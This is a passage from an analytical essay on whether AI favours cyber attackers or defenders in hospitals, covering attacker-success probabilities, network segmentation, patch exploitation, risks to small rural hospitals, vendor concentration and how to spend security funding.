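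Murphy and Stone also expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in detecting intruders, since an organisation can watch its whole network and an intruder must do something noticeable sooner or later. CSET argues that defenders can also delay attackers by putting obstacles in their way, and that if AI does the routine work reliably, defenders can gain more from it than attackers do. Both arguments apply better to hospitals than the arguments about patching do, because a hospital controls its own network.

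### The case for attack

The oldest argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one open machine. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) makes this argument in terms of probability. An attack along any one path succeeds only if every step works, but the attacker needs only one of many paths to succeed.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 machines, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of getting into each one and going on to do serious damage. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding on at least one machine. Patching half the machines perfectly would still leave a 39% chance.

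A hospital can lower these chances by dividing its network so that the attacker has to get past one more barrier. If only one attempt in ten gets past it, the same arithmetic gives a chance of 0.01% for each machine and about 10% overall. In reality the chances are not independent, since one flaw may affect every machine of the same model and one badly set firewall may open every barrier. But the example shows why a hospital doesn't have to make every machine perfect.

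Patches also show attackers where the flaws are, and Murphy and Stone have some direct evidence that AI makes patches easier to use this way. One of the two exploited several serious flaws within hours, using only a 2024 model, public descriptions of the flaws and the record of changes to the code. A patch can also point to flaws it doesn't fix. In July 2025, days after Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, Chinese state hackers were exploiting a similar one that had no patch.

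Nobody has a complete answer to this for machines that miss their updates. Schneier and Raghavan accept that some equipment will never get patches fast enough and recommend putting it behind restrictive, constantly updated firewalls. The NCSC's operations director also said "We all have systems we can't patch," according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, and he expects network design to matter more as a result. The WannaCry attack supports this approach, since well-managed firewalls would have protected the NHS's unpatched machines.

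Attackers can also put up with unreliable tools. A criminal can keep retrying an AI-written exploit that fails nine times out of ten, but nobody should install an AI-written patch for an infusion pump that fails even once in ten times. CNAS expects this difference to favour attackers as AI takes over more of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the lack of standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools slows their adoption in critical sectors but doesn't slow criminals.

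*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers evidence against the idea that attackers must win, drawn from live hacking contests in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time. Even when a defence counted only if the service stayed up, the study found no statistically significant difference between the success of the defenders and that of the attackers trying to get in. This doesn't prove that the sides were equal, and defenders in such a contest can change their own machines immediately, which most hospitals can't do with a scanner.

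In their report, the National Academies expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near future, because attackers can work in fewer, faster steps while defenders have to coordinate across teams and install patches carefully. They think defence may gain more over a longer period if AI can check and repair systems continuously. CSET doesn't think there is a single answer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for each side from earlier writers.

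This is mostly expert judgement. The National Academies acknowledge that there is no accepted way to measure how AI is changing the balance between attack and defence. For hospitals, the nearest thing to a measurement comes from the security company Fortified. Healthcare organisations fixed 6% of the risks they identified in the first half of 2026, down from 23% a year earlier, according to Paubox. The number of serious vulnerabilities the average organisation encountered also rose by 60%.

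The share of risks fixed fell partly because organisations fixed fewer of them, not only because their lists grew. If all identified risks grew by 60%, an organisation that fixed 23 out of 100 in 2025 fixed about 10 out of 160 in 2026. This is consistent with defenders falling behind, although Fortified's "risks" include weak suppliers and old passwords as well as unpatched software, and its clients may not be typical.

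### Whether small hospitals end up worse off

Downing and the NCSC both expect a growing divide between organisations that keep up and those that don't. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of patching times at large and small hospitals, so the case for a divide rests on differences in their money and staffing.

Small hospitals could become less safe even if their own security stays the same. Murphy and Stone argue that many weak organisations have escaped attack because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacking a small clinic takes $5,000 worth of a criminal's time and has a 10% chance of bringing in $30,000. The expected return of $3,000 is less than the cost, so the criminal leaves the clinic alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes worthwhile.

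Obscurity probably protected hospitals less than it protected other small organisations, because healthcare is already one of criminals' top targets. But Murphy and Stone's argument should still apply to the smallest hospitals and clinics, which have the least to steal.

Those hospitals also have the least to spend on a response. Christian Dameff, who co-directs a healthcare security centre at the University of California San Diego, told a conference that rural hospitals "lose a ton of money" and rely on their communities to rescue them, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market will fix this, since security companies have little reason to design products for a small, scattered group of customers. Even a hospital with free access to the best model would need people to supervise it and fit it into daily work. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that governments pay for engineers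 to work inside such organisations.

Poorer hospitals also share in some of the gains. A rural clinic whose vendor hosts its records system gets each update on the same day as a major teaching hospital with the same vendor. It may even be safer than a richer hospital that runs its own servers and takes three months to update them. For software like this, whether the vendor hosts the system matters more than the hospital's wealth. Money matters more for bedside equipment, because wealthy hospitals can replace their old devices, which poorer ones may then buy second-hand.

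Moving hospitals to a few large vendors creates a different danger, because an attack on one vendor can disrupt many hospitals at once. Change Healthcare was handling roughly half of all American medical claims when criminals shut it down in 2024. Many hospitals that had fully patched their own systems still couldn't get paid. Small hospitals may well be right to accept this risk in return for automatic updates, but they need a way to work when the vendor is down.

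### What the money could buy instead

If UPGRADE's funding of more than $50 million were divided among the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States, each would get about $8,300, which isn't enough to replace a CT scanner. The tools UPGRADE is funding may not work, but if the research produced one that many hospitals could use and afford to run, it would be good value by comparison.

A single hospital faces a different choice, between replacing old devices and isolating them. Suppose it has $500,000 and 100 devices that will never get another patch. If replacing a device costs $25,000, it can replace 20 and leave 80 exposed. If isolating one costs $2,000, it can isolate all 100 for $200,000 and spend the rest on staff to maintain the barriers. (These prices are invented too.) If isolation stops nine attacks in ten, the remaining risk is about the same as that from 10 exposed devices. Replacement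 would be the better use of the money only if isolation stopped fewer than one attack in five.

Replacement has advantages that this sum leaves out. The maker of a new connected device normally has a legal duty to supply patches, and the device can stay on the network. Isolation also weakens if nobody maintains it. A sensible hospital would isolate most of its old devices immediately and save its replacement money for those that patients need connected.

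Some of the money could go towards recovering from attacks. ARPA-H's *Modern Cyber Defenses* describes CRASHCART, a mobile system that restores essential connections and supports critical clinical work after ransomware has disabled a hospital's network. It could shorten the outage, which is what harms patients, although it wouldn't close any flaw or shorten any exposure window. It would be just as useful if the attacker got in with a stolen password.
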